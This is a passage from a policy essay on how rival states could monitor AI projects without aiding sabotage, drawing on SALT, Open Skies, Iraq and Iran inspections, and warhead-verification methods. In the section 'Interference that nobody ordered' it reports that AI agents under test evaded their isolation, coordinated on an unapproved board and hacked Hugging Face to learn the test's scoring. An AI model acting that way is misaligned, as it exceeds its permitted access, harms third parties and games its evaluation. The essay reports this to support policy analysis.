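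Acton regards such unilateral steps as the most promising, beginning with appointing a senior official to make war planners consider a target's other functions. He also suggests a norm against any cyber interference with command systems, but admits it would be very hard to define and carry out. An AI version of this norm would be harder to agree on, because states that wanted to protect their monitoring from cyberattacks would also be relying on cyberattacks to enforce MAIM.

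### Security or concealment?

A watched state can impede monitoring just by securing its AI laboratories. The laboratories have good reason to want this security, because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want developers to guard weights from terrorists, and they class the theft of weights by a rival state as sabotage, a step above spying on their escalation ladder. Yet the same security measures also prevent a foreign intelligence service from learning what the model is for.

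SALT offers two rules for separating legitimate secrecy from concealment. One exempted current construction practices from its ban on concealment. For AI this exemption would be too generous, because datacentres already have windowless walls, guards, encrypted traffic and contracts that hide the tenant's name. It would also be too strict, because laboratories that are now poorly protected against state spies would have to change their practices to become secure, and the exemption would not cover changes made after the signing. American crews had this problem with the larger shelters they began to use over Minuteman silos in 1973. The AI industry also redesigns its buildings every few years, so "current" practice would soon be out of date.

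The INF Treaty's exemption for cover that goes with normal operations would work better. It would, in effect, permit anything that a company with nothing to hide would also do. Such a company would put a roof over its servers and encrypt its weights, but it would probably not bury a datacentre at several times the normal cost. Other cases would be arguable, such as piping waste heat into a lake, which hides the heat from a thermal satellite but may also be a cheap way to cool chips.

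The other SALT rule allowed each side to encrypt its missile telemetry unless this impeded verification. It suits AI badly because encrypting telemetry took away a signal the rival had been receiving, whereas a training run sends no comparable signal outside the building. Relevance to verification was already hard to show with missiles, and it would be a poor test for AI because almost any file in a laboratory might bear on whether a recursion was under way.

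START I's later approach, a duty to hand over specified measurements, is more promising. A laboratory could report how much computation it had used without revealing its weights. This suggests drawing the line instead between a project's contents and its size. Keeping weights, code and research ideas secret would count as ordinary security, while hiding a building, its power supply or its chips would count as concealment. That line seems workable for a limit on the number of chips in one place, because a state could protect everything a thief would want and still let its rivals check the limit.

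It would not help with a ban on recursion, because the evidence of whether people or AI systems direct the research is in the messages, code and experiment records that good security protects. A government could truthfully say it had hidden only trade secrets, and its rivals would still not know whether it had broken the ban.

### Interference that nobody ordered

In an attack from 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed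 to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main aim was apparently to find out how the test's scoring worked.

The victim here was a company, and no treaty was at stake. But agents that can break into Hugging Face might also get into a firm that sells satellite images, or alter a model that an intelligence agency later downloads. The 1972 promise would help little, because it bound the two governments and did not mention private companies.

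General international law fills part of the gap. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for what its own organs do, even when they exceed their orders. If a defence ministry's AI agent attacked a satellite company against instructions, its government would very likely be responsible. A state is responsible for a private company's conduct only in narrower circumstances, chiefly when it instructed, directed or controlled that conduct, or later adopted it as its own. A state must also not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights, a rule that the International Court of Justice applied in 1949 after mines damaged British warships off Albania. So a government would bear little responsibility for a company's uncontrolled agents while it didn't know about them, and much more if it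 found out and let them continue.

The rule for space is stricter. The Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do there. If stray agents took over an American company's satellite and jammed a Chinese one, Washington would probably be responsible. If the same agents disabled the Chinese satellite's ground station over the internet, Washington could reasonably deny responsibility, although China would lose the same images.

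Attribution would be harder than in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI had its agents' records and still needed a week after the attack ended to identify the agents responsible. A foreign government would have to ask the country it suspected. A body like the Standing Consultative Commission, which could hear complaints of "unintended interference", would be useful. But a government that had ordered an attack could blame a stray agent, and that explanation has been believable since July 2026.

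An innocent government could make its denial more credible by stopping the agents at once and handing over their messages. But the messages would also show the victim what the agents could do and how they had got in, so the government might well prefer to withhold them, even if the victim then doubts its denial.

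## Why does monitoring also help an attacker?

The satellites that checked the SALT limits on missile launchers also helped American planners target those launchers. In August 1960, the same month the United States recovered its first film from a spy satellite, the Eisenhower administration set up a staff to keep a single national target list and write a single plan for nuclear war. Until then, the United States had known much of the Soviet interior only from old maps, captured German photographs and a few U-2 flights. By mid-1964, American satellites had photographed every Soviet long-range missile complex then known.

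Hexagon, the main American satellite for photographing large areas from 1971 to 1984, collected images for both treaty monitoring and missile targeting on the same flights. Its panoramic cameras covered enough ground for analysts to count silos across the Soviet Union, which made it valuable for verifying SALT. Twelve of the satellites, launched between 1973 and 1980, also carried a mapping camera. Aiming a missile requires the target's exact coordinates, and the Soviet Union deliberately misplaced locations on its public maps, so the American military used the mapping photographs to find the correct positions.

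The same president could want reconnaissance both to verify a treaty and to find targets. In July 1980, a year after signing SALT II, Carter signed Presidential Directive 59, which called for more flexible plans to attack Soviet forces and command posts. The officials who drafted it wanted reconnaissance good enough to find targets during a nuclear war and to check what was left after a strike. Soviet planners presumably used their own satellites in much the same way, though few of their records are public.

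The 1972 clauses protected satellites used for verification but did not require a government to keep the photographs from its targeting staff. The ban on concealment also helped those staff, since they could see any silo left uncovered for treaty analysts. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Jane Vaynman notes that American intelligence officials at first welcomed formal agreements partly because a Soviet promise not to hide things reduced the work needed from scarce satellites. She thinks this may have made the watched side slightly less secure, though only indirectly.

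Both governments could accept the arrangement mainly because knowing the silos' locations was not enough to win a nuclear war. Photographic satellites could not find submarines at sea and had trouble finding missiles on trucks, so an attacker who destroyed every silo would still have faced retaliation. Even the later roof-opening displays exposed only one base for a few hours, after which the launchers could drive away.

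The arrangement became less comfortable in the late 1970s, when Soviet missiles grew accurate enough for many Americans to fear a strike on the Minuteman silos. In response, the Carter administration planned to shuttle 200 new missiles among 4,600 shelters, but it did not ask Moscow to stop taking photographs.

### Too little monitoring, or too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states seldom agree to limit weapons, even when arms races cost both sides a lot, because monitoring an agreement can also give the other side a military advantage. A state could dispel fears that it is cheating by letting inspectors look everywhere, but the inspectors would also learn things that would help in a war against it. The paper calls this the transparency-security trade-off.

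In the model, state A monitors state B, which could secretly arm. In each period B decides whether to attempt this, which costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. A learns of a successful attempt at once and detects a failed one with probability *τ*, which is usually higher when B admits inspectors. A can then respond with anything from sanctions to an arms build-up or a military strike.

An agreement must first make cheating unattractive to B. If a payoff in the next period is worth about as much as one today, the condition is:

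*(λ + (1 − λ)τ) × S ≥ λG − k*

*S* is what the two sides save by avoiding arming and conflict, and A can offer B up to that amount as a reward for complying. *G* is how much better off B would be if newly armed than if caught and punished. The right-hand side is B's expected gain from cheating. The left-hand side is the reward B can expect to lose, either because the attempt succeeds and the new weapon reveals the cheating or because A detects a failed attempt.

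Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt costs B 1 unit and has a 10 percent chance of producing a weapon worth 60. B then expects to gain 5 by cheating. If the reward for complying is worth 10, B will comply only if cheating carries at least a 50 percent chance of losing that reward. The 10 percent of attempts that succeed would all expose B, so A's monitors must detect about 44 percent of failed attempts to bring the total chance to 50 percent.

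Monitoring must also not tempt A to attack. In simplified form, this condition is:

*a(τ) + b ≤ T*

Here *a(τ)* is what A could get from a war or arms race while B is open to monitoring, *b* is what B could get by expelling the monitors and arming, and *T* is the total the two sides can divide from the next period on. If *a(τ)* and *b* add up to more than *T*, no bargain can give both sides as much as they would expect from breaking it. Monitoring that reveals more raises *a(τ)*, because A learns where B is weak.

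So *τ* must be high enough to deter B but low enough that A would not rather attack. Suppose inspections in the example would also reveal gaps in B's air defences, and A would rather attack than keep the agreement once *τ* passed 40 percent. No agreement would then be possible, because deterring B takes 44 percent. If the inspectors could do their work without seeing the air defences, the upper limit might rise to 60 percent, and any level between 44 and 60 percent would work.

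States can avoid the problem if satellites and spies already provide enough monitoring, since A then learns nothing it would not have learned anyway. Coe and Vaynman count SALT I as such a case. Their model also implies that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

The arms talks of the 1920s and 1930s are one of the cases used to test the model. The great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in yards that spies could watch. They failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces, which would have required inspectors. Britain was one of the main opponents of inspection. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some British stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and that the country's safety depended on nobody knowing it. Part of the worry was that France might stop believing Britain's promise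 to defend it. Monitoring can therefore weaken a state even when it doesn't reveal targets to an attacker.

For the Cold War, they contrast SALT I with a similar American proposal in 1964 to freeze missile numbers, which failed, and attribute the difference to better satellites. Better satellites surely helped, but the Soviet Union was also far behind in missiles in 1964 and had roughly caught up by 1972, which made a freeze much easier for Moscow to accept.

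Two of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. One is that there are no false alarms, and Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that frequent false alarms would make an agreement harder to sustain. In the earlier invented example of monitoring for covert AI projects, 95 of 135 alarms were false.

The model also assumes that a state that succeeds in arming will reveal its new strength at once so that it can bargain with it. A state that built superintelligence in defiance of MAIM would have good reason to hide its success until nobody could stop it. If B hid its success in the numerical example, monitors would have to detect 56 percent of failed attempts instead of 44 percent.

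### Proving what monitors did not collect

In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman extends the argument by examining how new technology changes the trade-off. He considers how much a state can see without permission, how well the watched state can hide things, and what he calls demonstrable control. A monitor has demonstrable control if it can limit what it collects and prove to the watched state that it has done so.

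A host can only partly control what a human inspector learns. It can choose the inspector's route and confiscate any notes, but it cannot stop the inspector from looking around or check what they remember. Vaynman writes that American and Soviet inspection teams routinely gathered intelligence and that both sides quietly accepted it. A fixed camera is easier to trust because both sides can agree on its resolution and where it points.

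Vaynman judges small satellites favorably because they let states see more from outside, where demonstrable control hardly matters. She judges AI unfavorably overall, although it also improves unilateral monitoring and might help with the old problem of counting and tracking mobile missiles. She therefore expects AI to make agreements easier when they need no inspections, but warns that the software can fail in unexpected ways.

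Her pessimism is mostly about using AI in inspections. A host that lets a foreign camera into a factory can see where the camera points, but can't know what the software will infer from the picture. A detail that is harmless alone may become valuable once software combines it with other sources, so the host no longer knows what it needs to hide. The monitoring state could explain its software, but that might expose methods it also uses for other military work. Even the software's owners may be unable to explain exactly how a neural network reaches its answers.

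Vaynman also expects AI to help states hide violations, for example by fooling a rival's software. She concludes that AI makes agreements less likely overall. This is awkward for a regime that monitors AI projects, because AI would help most with satellite images but create the most distrust inside the datacentre, where a rival has to look to learn what the datacentre is for.

Some of her premises are out of date. In 2021, the leading image fakes were made with pairs of competing neural networks, which took some skill. Now anyone can produce a convincing picture from a written description, which strengthens her concern about deception. She also treated the algorithms as closely guarded secrets, but several companies now publish capable models. Two governments could therefore start with a model that both had examined, though each would still need proof that the other was running it unaltered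 and not feeding the results into something else.

The AI in Vaynman's analysis mostly sorted images. Current systems can also write code and act on a network, so a host must worry about what a monitor's software might do as well as what it might see. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a government could hardly promise that its monitoring agents would always stay within agreed bounds. This makes control even harder to demonstrate than she thought.

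### Inspectors and air strikes

The UN Special Commission, set up in 1991 to rid Iraq of its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, relied on governments for experts and intelligence. The Washington Post reported in March 1999 that American agencies had for three years placed agents and equipment in the commission's teams to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, without telling the commission. Coe and Vaynman, citing a 2018 study by Gregory Koblentz, add that the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

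Richard Butler, who led the commission, denied that it had spied for the United States. American officials acknowledged giving the inspectors technical help but denied using them to undermine the Iraqi government. Butler's denial could be honest even if the newspaper was right, because it reported that the agencies had deceived the commission too. The American denial is harder to reconcile with the evidence, since the United States was openly trying to remove Saddam Hussein and had every reason to use what it heard.

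The inspectors could not easily have investigated Iraq's weapons programmes without also learning how Saddam was protected. Iraq's Special Security Office was responsible both for hiding the programmes and for protecting him, so an inspector who interviewed its staff about weapons would also learn about his bodyguards. His palaces were large enough to hide a laboratory, but he also lived in them. In December 1998, hours after the inspectors left, the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes whose targets included buildings of Iraq's security services. The planners had other sources, so this does not prove that they used the inspectors' findings, but an Iraqi official would probably have assumed that they did.

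Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspections to protect the regime, not because it had weapons to hide. Most of the visits it blocked were to palaces and security offices, and in captured recordings Saddam's officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. This argument fits the later years better than the early ones. Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995, so at first it had both motives. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes but kept resisting inspections, and senior American officials took the resistance as evidence of weapons.

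That mistake is another reason to doubt Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that a rival would confirm its intentions by hardening its facilities and refusing all transparency.

However, Coe and Vaynman overstate their case when they suggest that there would have been no war in 2003 without the trade-off. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and entered presidential palaces, but the United States still invaded four months later. Better access does little to prevent war if the monitoring state has other reasons to attack.

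Iran made similar accusations against the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear facilities. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites. Iranian officials said a biased report by the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, had helped bring about the attacks. They also accused the agency of giving Israel confidential information, including the names of nuclear scientists. Israel killed more than a dozen such scientists during the war. In early July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and the inspectors left.

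Grossi denied that his report had led to war and said most of its contents were not new. During the fighting, he said the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a bomb. Iran did not support the claim about leaked names with evidence outsiders could check.

The attackers did not need inspectors to find the main sites, because an Iranian exile group had revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002 and Western leaders had announced the one at Fordow in 2009. The agency's regular reports did contain useful detail, such as how much enriched uranium Iran had and which plants were producing it. But the agency routinely sent these reports to its member governments, so an attacker could have used them without a leak.

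Coe and Vaynman discussed this risk in 2019, noting that the 2015 nuclear deal provided for close monitoring of civilian reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases, where visits might have given the United States targeting information. Ten years after the deal, however, the attackers bombed the enrichment plants that inspectors had been visiting.

That complicates a later argument by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). They say states accepted nuclear inspections because a visit to a power plant revealed little about the rest of a country's military strength. They think AI inspections would be much harder to accept because civilian and military uses are so mixed that checking one would expose the other.

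They are probably right about AI, but the Iranian case shows another danger. An inspector who learns only about the agreed subject may still help an attacker if that subject is the target. Vaynman wrote in 2021 that the trade-off cannot be removed if the information needed for verification is itself what makes a state vulnerable.

### From watching a datacentre to attacking it

Under MAIM, a state monitors the same project it threatens to sabotage. The possible targets that Hendrycks and colleagues name include nearby power plants and the cooling equipment that analysts count from above.

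The table gives examples from each rung of their escalation ladder. Its last column is an inference from those examples.

| Rung | Examples | What the attacker must learn first |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, getting into their devices and facilities | Who works on the project |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, quietly degrading training | Which model matters and where it is being trained |
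| Overt cyberattack | Disabling a datacentre or power plant, deleting code | What the project depends on |
| Physical attack | Striking a datacentre or its power supply | Its exact location |
| Broader hostilities | Attacking many datacentres, threatening other assets | What else the rival values |

Hendrycks and colleagues treat espionage as the way to learn what to target. Monitoring in MAIM therefore helps a government judge whether an attack is justified and also makes the attack possible.

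A satellite could not damage the missile silo it photographed, so a government that wanted to destroy the silo also had to launch a missile, which its rival would probably detect. But a spy inside a computer network may need only to issue another command to sabotage it. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* also argues that states may refuse to negotiate over anything made in networked factories, because a rival that breaks in to check for violations could also tamper with production.

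A government that loses its access to a network can no longer use it to monitor or sabotage the project. If it expected to lose access, it might decide to sabotage the project while it still could.

James Fearon, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, sees a possible benefit in hidden intrusions. A military that cannot be sure its systems are uncompromised may lose confidence in any complicated operation, which could make both sides more cautious about starting one. The same doubt might discourage a government from pursuing superintelligence, since it could not be sure its training run was free of sabotage. But this doubt could also lead the government to blame an ordinary failure on its rival.

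Hendrycks and colleagues would like states to rely less on espionage, and compare their idea of mutual observation to the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory. That treaty is a mixed precedent. The flights followed known routes and used agreed sensors, but the United States withdrew in November 2020. Vaynman recounts that some in the American debate claimed Russia was using the flights to collect intelligence on critical infrastructure, though many experts doubted this. An observer interested in datacentres and power stations would face the same suspicion, and it would be more justified.

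Maven shows how closely analysis and targeting can be joined. The Pentagon started the project in 2017 to sort through drone video, and NGA took over much of its computer-vision work in 2023. Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, uses computer-vision detections to help military staff choose targets and match them with weapons. The system had become a standard tool by the spring of 2025. NATO bought a version that spring, and the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract to about $1.3 billion in May.

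If Maven recognises a row of cooling towers, the result could go into an estimate of a rival's computing capacity or onto a list of targets. The label alone does not put a building in danger, because commanders still have to choose a target and approve a strike. But China cannot observe those decisions inside the American military.

### Should AI projects be easy to attack?

Hendrycks and colleagues do not want to keep a monitoring regime's information entirely separate from attack planning, because MAIM works only if states can stop a dangerous project. They point to the ABM Treaty, in which the superpowers agreed to remain vulnerable to each other's missiles, and suggest similar understandings against fortifying datacentres. They also recommend building large datacentres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

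Karl Mueller, also in Kreps and colleagues, thinks this kind of vulnerability could invite an attack. He accepts that vulnerability can reassure a rival and that openness about a project can reduce suspicion. But openness also makes the project easier to hit, and a state cannot protect its AI industry as well as possible while leaving it exposed to reassure others. His first recommendation is that a state reduce any apparent weakness that might tempt a major rival worried about its progress.

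He argues that a defence that makes an attack unlikely to succeed will deter it only if the attempt is expensive. Invading a country costs a great deal even when it fails, but some ways of sabotaging an AI project cost very little, so a government might try them even if they would probably fail. It may also hope to escape blame. The threat of similar retaliation might not deter a state that is losing the race, since it would be risking a weaker project to stop a stronger one.

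The ABM Treaty is a weaker precedent for deliberate vulnerability than it appears. It left cities and most missile silos without defences, but each side kept submarines that a first strike could not reliably destroy, so neither could gain much by attacking first. Under MAIM, the AI project itself is exposed, so a successful first strike would remove or delay what the attacker feared.

Hendrycks and his co-authors could answer that a state which loses an AI project still has its nuclear weapons, so it is not defenceless and need not rush into war. That is a good answer as long as its nuclear forces can survive, but Hendrycks and his co-authors also warn that advanced AI might find mobile missile launchers or make submarines visible. Fearon doubts that AI could do this well enough to give a leader confidence in a disarming strike. Nobody could rehearse the strike under real conditions, and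 the defender could use decoys, move its launchers unpredictably and add other ways to deliver a bomb.

If Fearon is right, a state that falls behind in AI has less to fear, so it has less reason to attack a rival's project just because it can observe it. MAIM would be safer but less necessary. If he is wrong, the hidden nuclear forces that made satellite photography tolerable in 1972 would be in danger, and any improvement in AI-enabled surveillance could look like preparation for a first strike.

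In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field. They consider such a war especially plausible if the leading state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate the others. On this view, hiding a project would not remove a rival's reason to attack, and might increase its fear. They still think carefully designed deterrence could be one alternative to racing.

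Much of the dispute is about whether rivals should be able to attack a project, rather than whether they should be able to observe it. A government could let others observe its datacentre while protecting it against sabotage. Mueller's advice is compatible with this, although protection and openness would sometimes conflict. MAIM's proponents would see a serious gap in this arrangement, because a rival could watch the project turn into a bid for superintelligence and have no way to stop it.

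## How could monitoring be separated from targeting?

To let rivals observe its datacentre without helping them attack it, a government would have to share some information and withhold the rest. Arms controllers have tried to do this with rules on how sharp a rival's pictures may be, how soon it gets them, what it may use them for and who else sees them. They have also designed devices that measure an object fully but report only whether it passed. The Open Skies Treaty combined most of the rules, so its history is the best evidence of how well they work.

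### Unarmed flights under agreed rules

Eisenhower proposed in July 1955 that the superpowers let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. Moscow refused, claiming the flights would be used for extensive spying, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*. President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, and the resulting treaty took effect in 2002. It eventually had 34 members in Europe, North America and northern Asia.

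The *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992) opened each member's whole territory, including its military bases, to unarmed observation flights, but restricted the equipment on board. Cameras could have a ground resolution no better than 30 centimetres, so two objects closer together than that would blur into one. The limit was 50 centimetres for infrared scanners and three metres for radar. Aircraft had to fly high enough to keep their sensors within these limits, and they could not circle over one place or intercept radio signals.

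The observed state could check most of this for itself. It had at least 24 hours' notice of the route and could put its own monitors on the aircraft. Covers that the crew could not remove from inside the aircraft blocked the sensors on the way to and from the observation route. The Russian Foreign Ministry has pointed out that inspectors also examined the software that converted the raw data into a shared format. The crew could not transmit anything during the flight, and afterwards they sealed the film and tapes with both sides present. The observed state was entitled to a copy, and other members could buy one.

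No satellite operator had offered such demonstrable control in 1972, but it covered only how the pictures were collected. Once the pictures reached a defence ministry, the observed state had to rely on a promise that members would use them "exclusively for the attainment of the purposes of this Treaty". The preamble described those purposes broadly, as openness about military activities, help with monitoring arms control agreements, and conflict prevention.

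### The charge that Russia was choosing targets

American officials began to publicly question that promise. *Pentagon official decries Russian flights over US* (Defense News, 2016) reports that Vincent Stewart, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress the flights gave Russia "incredible foundational intelligence" on American infrastructure, ports and bases. He was worried about what Russia could do with the images after the flights.

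*Two Views of the Open Skies Treaty* (Aftergood, 2017) describes how two American commanders gave a congressman different answers about the risk from Russia's surveillance flights under the treaty. General Robin Rand of the Air Force feared that Russia might keep the raw data from its new digital cameras and sharpen the images beyond the treaty's limit. Vice Admiral Terry Benedict, who ran the Navy's strategic missile programmes, saw no significant danger to nuclear forces. He noted that commercial satellites offered similar resolution and that the flights added little to Russia's other intelligence.

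In May 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty. *U.S. to Withdraw From Open Skies Treaty* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) reports that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo alleged that Moscow appeared to be using the images to prepare precision strikes on critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe. When reporters asked for details, Christopher Ford, an assistant secretary of state, said he could not give them and added that the practice was "not a violation per se". His remark is strange because the treaty has an exclusive-purpose rule. Perhaps he had no evidence that he could release, or the treaty's purposes were so broad that his lawyers doubted they could prove a breach.

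The charge may have been true, since Russian planners had reason to use good pictures of power stations. But they probably didn't need these flights to get them, for the reason Benedict gave. The United States had also flown over Russia nearly 200 times since 2002, while Russia had flown over the United States about 70 times. Washington's formal complaints concerned other actions by Russia, which had limited the length of flights over Kaliningrad, closed a strip along its border with Georgia's breakaway regions, and refused one flight in 2019. Davis notes in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* that no other member thought the Russian breaches serious enough to endanger the treaty.

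The American withdrawal took effect on 22 November 2020. Russia then demanded that the remaining members promise not to pass its data to the United States, and 16 European governments refused. Russia itself left on 18 December 2021, according to SIPRI. The other 32 members pledged to continue, but they can no longer fly over the United States or Russia, the two countries that mattered most.

So the restriction on what the images could be used for failed to reassure, whether or not Russia broke it. Nobody outside the Russian military could see what it did with the images, and the United States could not have disproved a similar charge against itself. A promise to use images of datacentres only for verification would have the same weakness, and would be even harder to believe from a military that uses a system like Maven.

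Inspectors could at least check the limit on resolution, but it suits datacentres badly. The cooling fans on Google's building in Omaha are 5.5 metres wide. At a resolution of 30 centimetres, a fan is about 18 times as wide as the smallest visible gap, so an analyst can count and measure the fans to estimate computing power. At three metres, a fan is less than twice as wide as that gap, and the measurement becomes unreliable. The building is still obvious, though, and an attacker can find its position. Blurring the pictures would therefore make the estimate unreliable long before it hid the target. It would also require governments to limit their own spy satellites, which Open Skies did not restrict.

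### How old must a picture be?

A sharp picture is of little use for aiming if the target has since moved. Suppose a satellite photographs a mobile missile launcher that can drive at 40 kilometres an hour. After one hour, the launcher could be anywhere within a circle of about 5,000 square kilometres. After 24 hours, the circle has a radius of 960 kilometres and covers 2.9 million square kilometres, slightly more than Argentina. Real launchers keep to passable roads and their crews have to rest, so the search area is smaller, but an attacker would still gain little by firing at a day-old position.

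Delaying the images separates monitoring from targeting when the number of weapons changes slowly but their positions change fast. A day-old picture is nearly as good as a new one for counting launchers, because a country cannot build many more overnight. The Open Skies Treaty made only limited use of delay. Its ban on transmission kept the images on the aircraft until it landed, but after that the treaty required no wait, and the film had to be developed within three or ten days, depending on who developed it.

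A datacentre does not move, so delay does not protect its location. The owner can still protect information about the inside, such as the layout of the halls, the ways into the network, and the weak points in the power and cooling. An attacker would want to know which hall holds the newest chips, whether one failed transformer would stop the whole site, and whether the chillers' control system can be reached from the internet.

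Most of that changes slowly too, so delay helps only with temporary weaknesses, such as a backup generator out for repair or a software flaw the owner will soon patch. If a company had to report its electricity use to foreign monitors, it could reasonably send the figures a few weeks late so that nobody could use them to time an attack. A delay of a few weeks would also do limited harm to verification if a recursion takes months, but half a year would be too long.

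Delay can even work against the watched state. Mark Daley of Western University in Canada warns in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that the state must consider what a rival may infer from stored data with future AI systems, as well as what the rival can infer now. An old photograph of a launcher becomes less useful for aiming over time, but an old record of a datacentre's power use might become more useful once better software can combine it with hiring records and chip shipments to work out how the laboratory operates.

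### Sensors and pictures that belong to everyone

The most successful shared monitoring system is the one built for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. It has 321 planned stations around the world to detect tremors in the ground, sound in the oceans and air, or radioactive particles in the air. The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, which analyses it and shares it with the treaty's signatories. According to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), much of the network is running although the treaty has never entered into force. On-site inspections to follow up suspicious signals cannot begin until it does.

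The network that monitors for nuclear tests is almost useless for targeting. A seismometer can locate an underground explosion, but it cannot find a missile silo or show how well it is defended. Governments can therefore host the stations and share all the data without exposing much else. Monitoring is kept separate from targeting mainly by the physics of the sensors. The international staff make it easier to trust that nobody has tampered with the results, and they leave governments to decide whether an event was a nuclear test.

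AI monitoring would need a signal that reveals a forbidden training run but little else. The closest candidate is probably a site's electricity use, which governments could agree to measure with sealed meters on substations. But a meter cannot distinguish training from other steady computing, and an owner can smooth out the load with batteries. Shared meters might help verify a limit on a datacentre's size, but they would not detect recursive self-improvement.

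In May 1978, French President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing proposed to the UN General Assembly an international satellite monitoring agency to help verify arms control agreements and monitor crises. It would have collected and interpreted satellite images internationally, much as the test-ban network later did with seismic data. A group of UN experts reported in 1981 that the agency was feasible and could grow in stages. It would begin by interpreting images that governments supplied, then build its own receiving stations, and eventually launch its own satellites. The agency was never created. The United States and the Soviet Union did not support it, since both already had better satellites and neither had much to gain by giving other governments pictures of its bases.

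Such an agency would be easier to set up now, because it could buy commercial images, and Epoch AI, a private group, already does part of the work for datacentres. The agency could report that a country had no site above an agreed size without publishing coordinates. This would help governments that have no satellites of their own. It would do little to separate monitoring from targeting in the United States or China, since both governments would go on using their own satellites for both purposes.

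Under Open Skies, states shared the pictures among themselves instead of entrusting them to an agency. The observed state got its own copy, so it knew what the other side had seen and could dispute false claims about it. Allies could also look at the evidence together. The Arms Control Association's *Open Skies Treaty* observes that pictures from the flights were much easier to use than images from secret satellites.

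But sharing does not stop anyone from using a picture to plan an attack, and it lets more governments do so. Russia's last dispute with the other members was about this risk, since any NATO country could have passed its copies to Washington. Photographs of a datacentre's roof would probably do little extra harm, given the images already on sale, but a shared drawing of its power supply would be more harmful.

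### Answers without the evidence

The problem is hardest in inspections of nuclear warheads. An inspector needs to know that an object is a real warhead, but the radiation that proves it can also reveal the design. Engineers therefore put an *information barrier* between the detector and the inspector. The detector takes the full measurement inside a sealed box, and electronics in the box compare it with an agreed standard and show only "pass" or "fail".

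Mayhew and colleagues describe two kinds of test. An attribute test checks whether a few measured quantities, such as the object's neutron emission rate, fall within agreed ranges. The ranges must be wide enough that a pass doesn't reveal the design, but narrow enough to exclude fakes. A template test compares the object's measurements with those recorded from one that both sides accept as genuine. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on an attribute system with an information barrier from 1996 to 2002, but the effort lost political momentum before they had settled how to prove that the equipment worked as claimed.

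A *zero-knowledge protocol* goes further by convincing inspectors that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed one for warheads in 2014. In a simplified example with invented numbers, neutrons passing through a genuine warhead leave 300 marks on one detector and 700 on another, a pattern the owner wants to keep secret. Before the test, the owner secretly puts 700 marks on the first detector and 300 on the second. A genuine warhead brings both to 1,000, so the inspectors see the same total on each and learn nothing about the pattern. A fake that left 450 marks on the first detector would bring its total to 1,150 instead of 1,000.

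The owner could cheat by choosing starting marks to suit the fake. To prevent this, the owner prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set to use on the suspect object and which on a warhead they already trust. If the owner has adjusted one set to suit the fake, the inspectors have a 50 percent chance of catching it in each round. After five rounds, the owner has about a 3 percent chance of cheating undetected.

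In the AI version, a chip or a device beside it would keep a tamper-evident log, and the laboratory would use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a training run had stayed below, say, 10²⁶ calculations without revealing its code or data. Such proofs need an exact statement, so they suit limits on computing much better than a ban on recursion, which would depend on inexact claims such as "people are still directing the research." A template test for AI would also have trouble, because a laboratory changes its software every week, whereas a type of warhead stays the same for decades.

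Even a device that only answers yes or no can leak a lot of information. If inspectors could ask whether last month's computing had exceeded any figure they chose, ten well-chosen questions would narrow the total to about a thousandth of the possible range. Fixing one question in advance prevents this, though Daley warns that even a series of summary reports may reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. He wants monitoring channels that keep evidence of compliance separable from everything else and let the monitored state check what they collected, which he calls "filterability". Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but he does not think this shows that a whole system could resist a hostile government.

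The proof would also cover only the chips that take part in it, so a state could still train the forbidden model in a hidden datacentre.

If the device reported that a datacentre had exceeded the limit, that report would itself be targeting intelligence under MAIM. The rival already knows where the datacentres are, and it would now know which one to attack. Supporters of MAIM might see this as an advantage, since only violators would be exposed. But a faulty device would then mark a compliant datacentre for sabotage, and because the barrier keeps the underlying evidence secret, the owner would find it hard to prove the mistake without revealing what the barrier was protecting.

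### Who would build the box?

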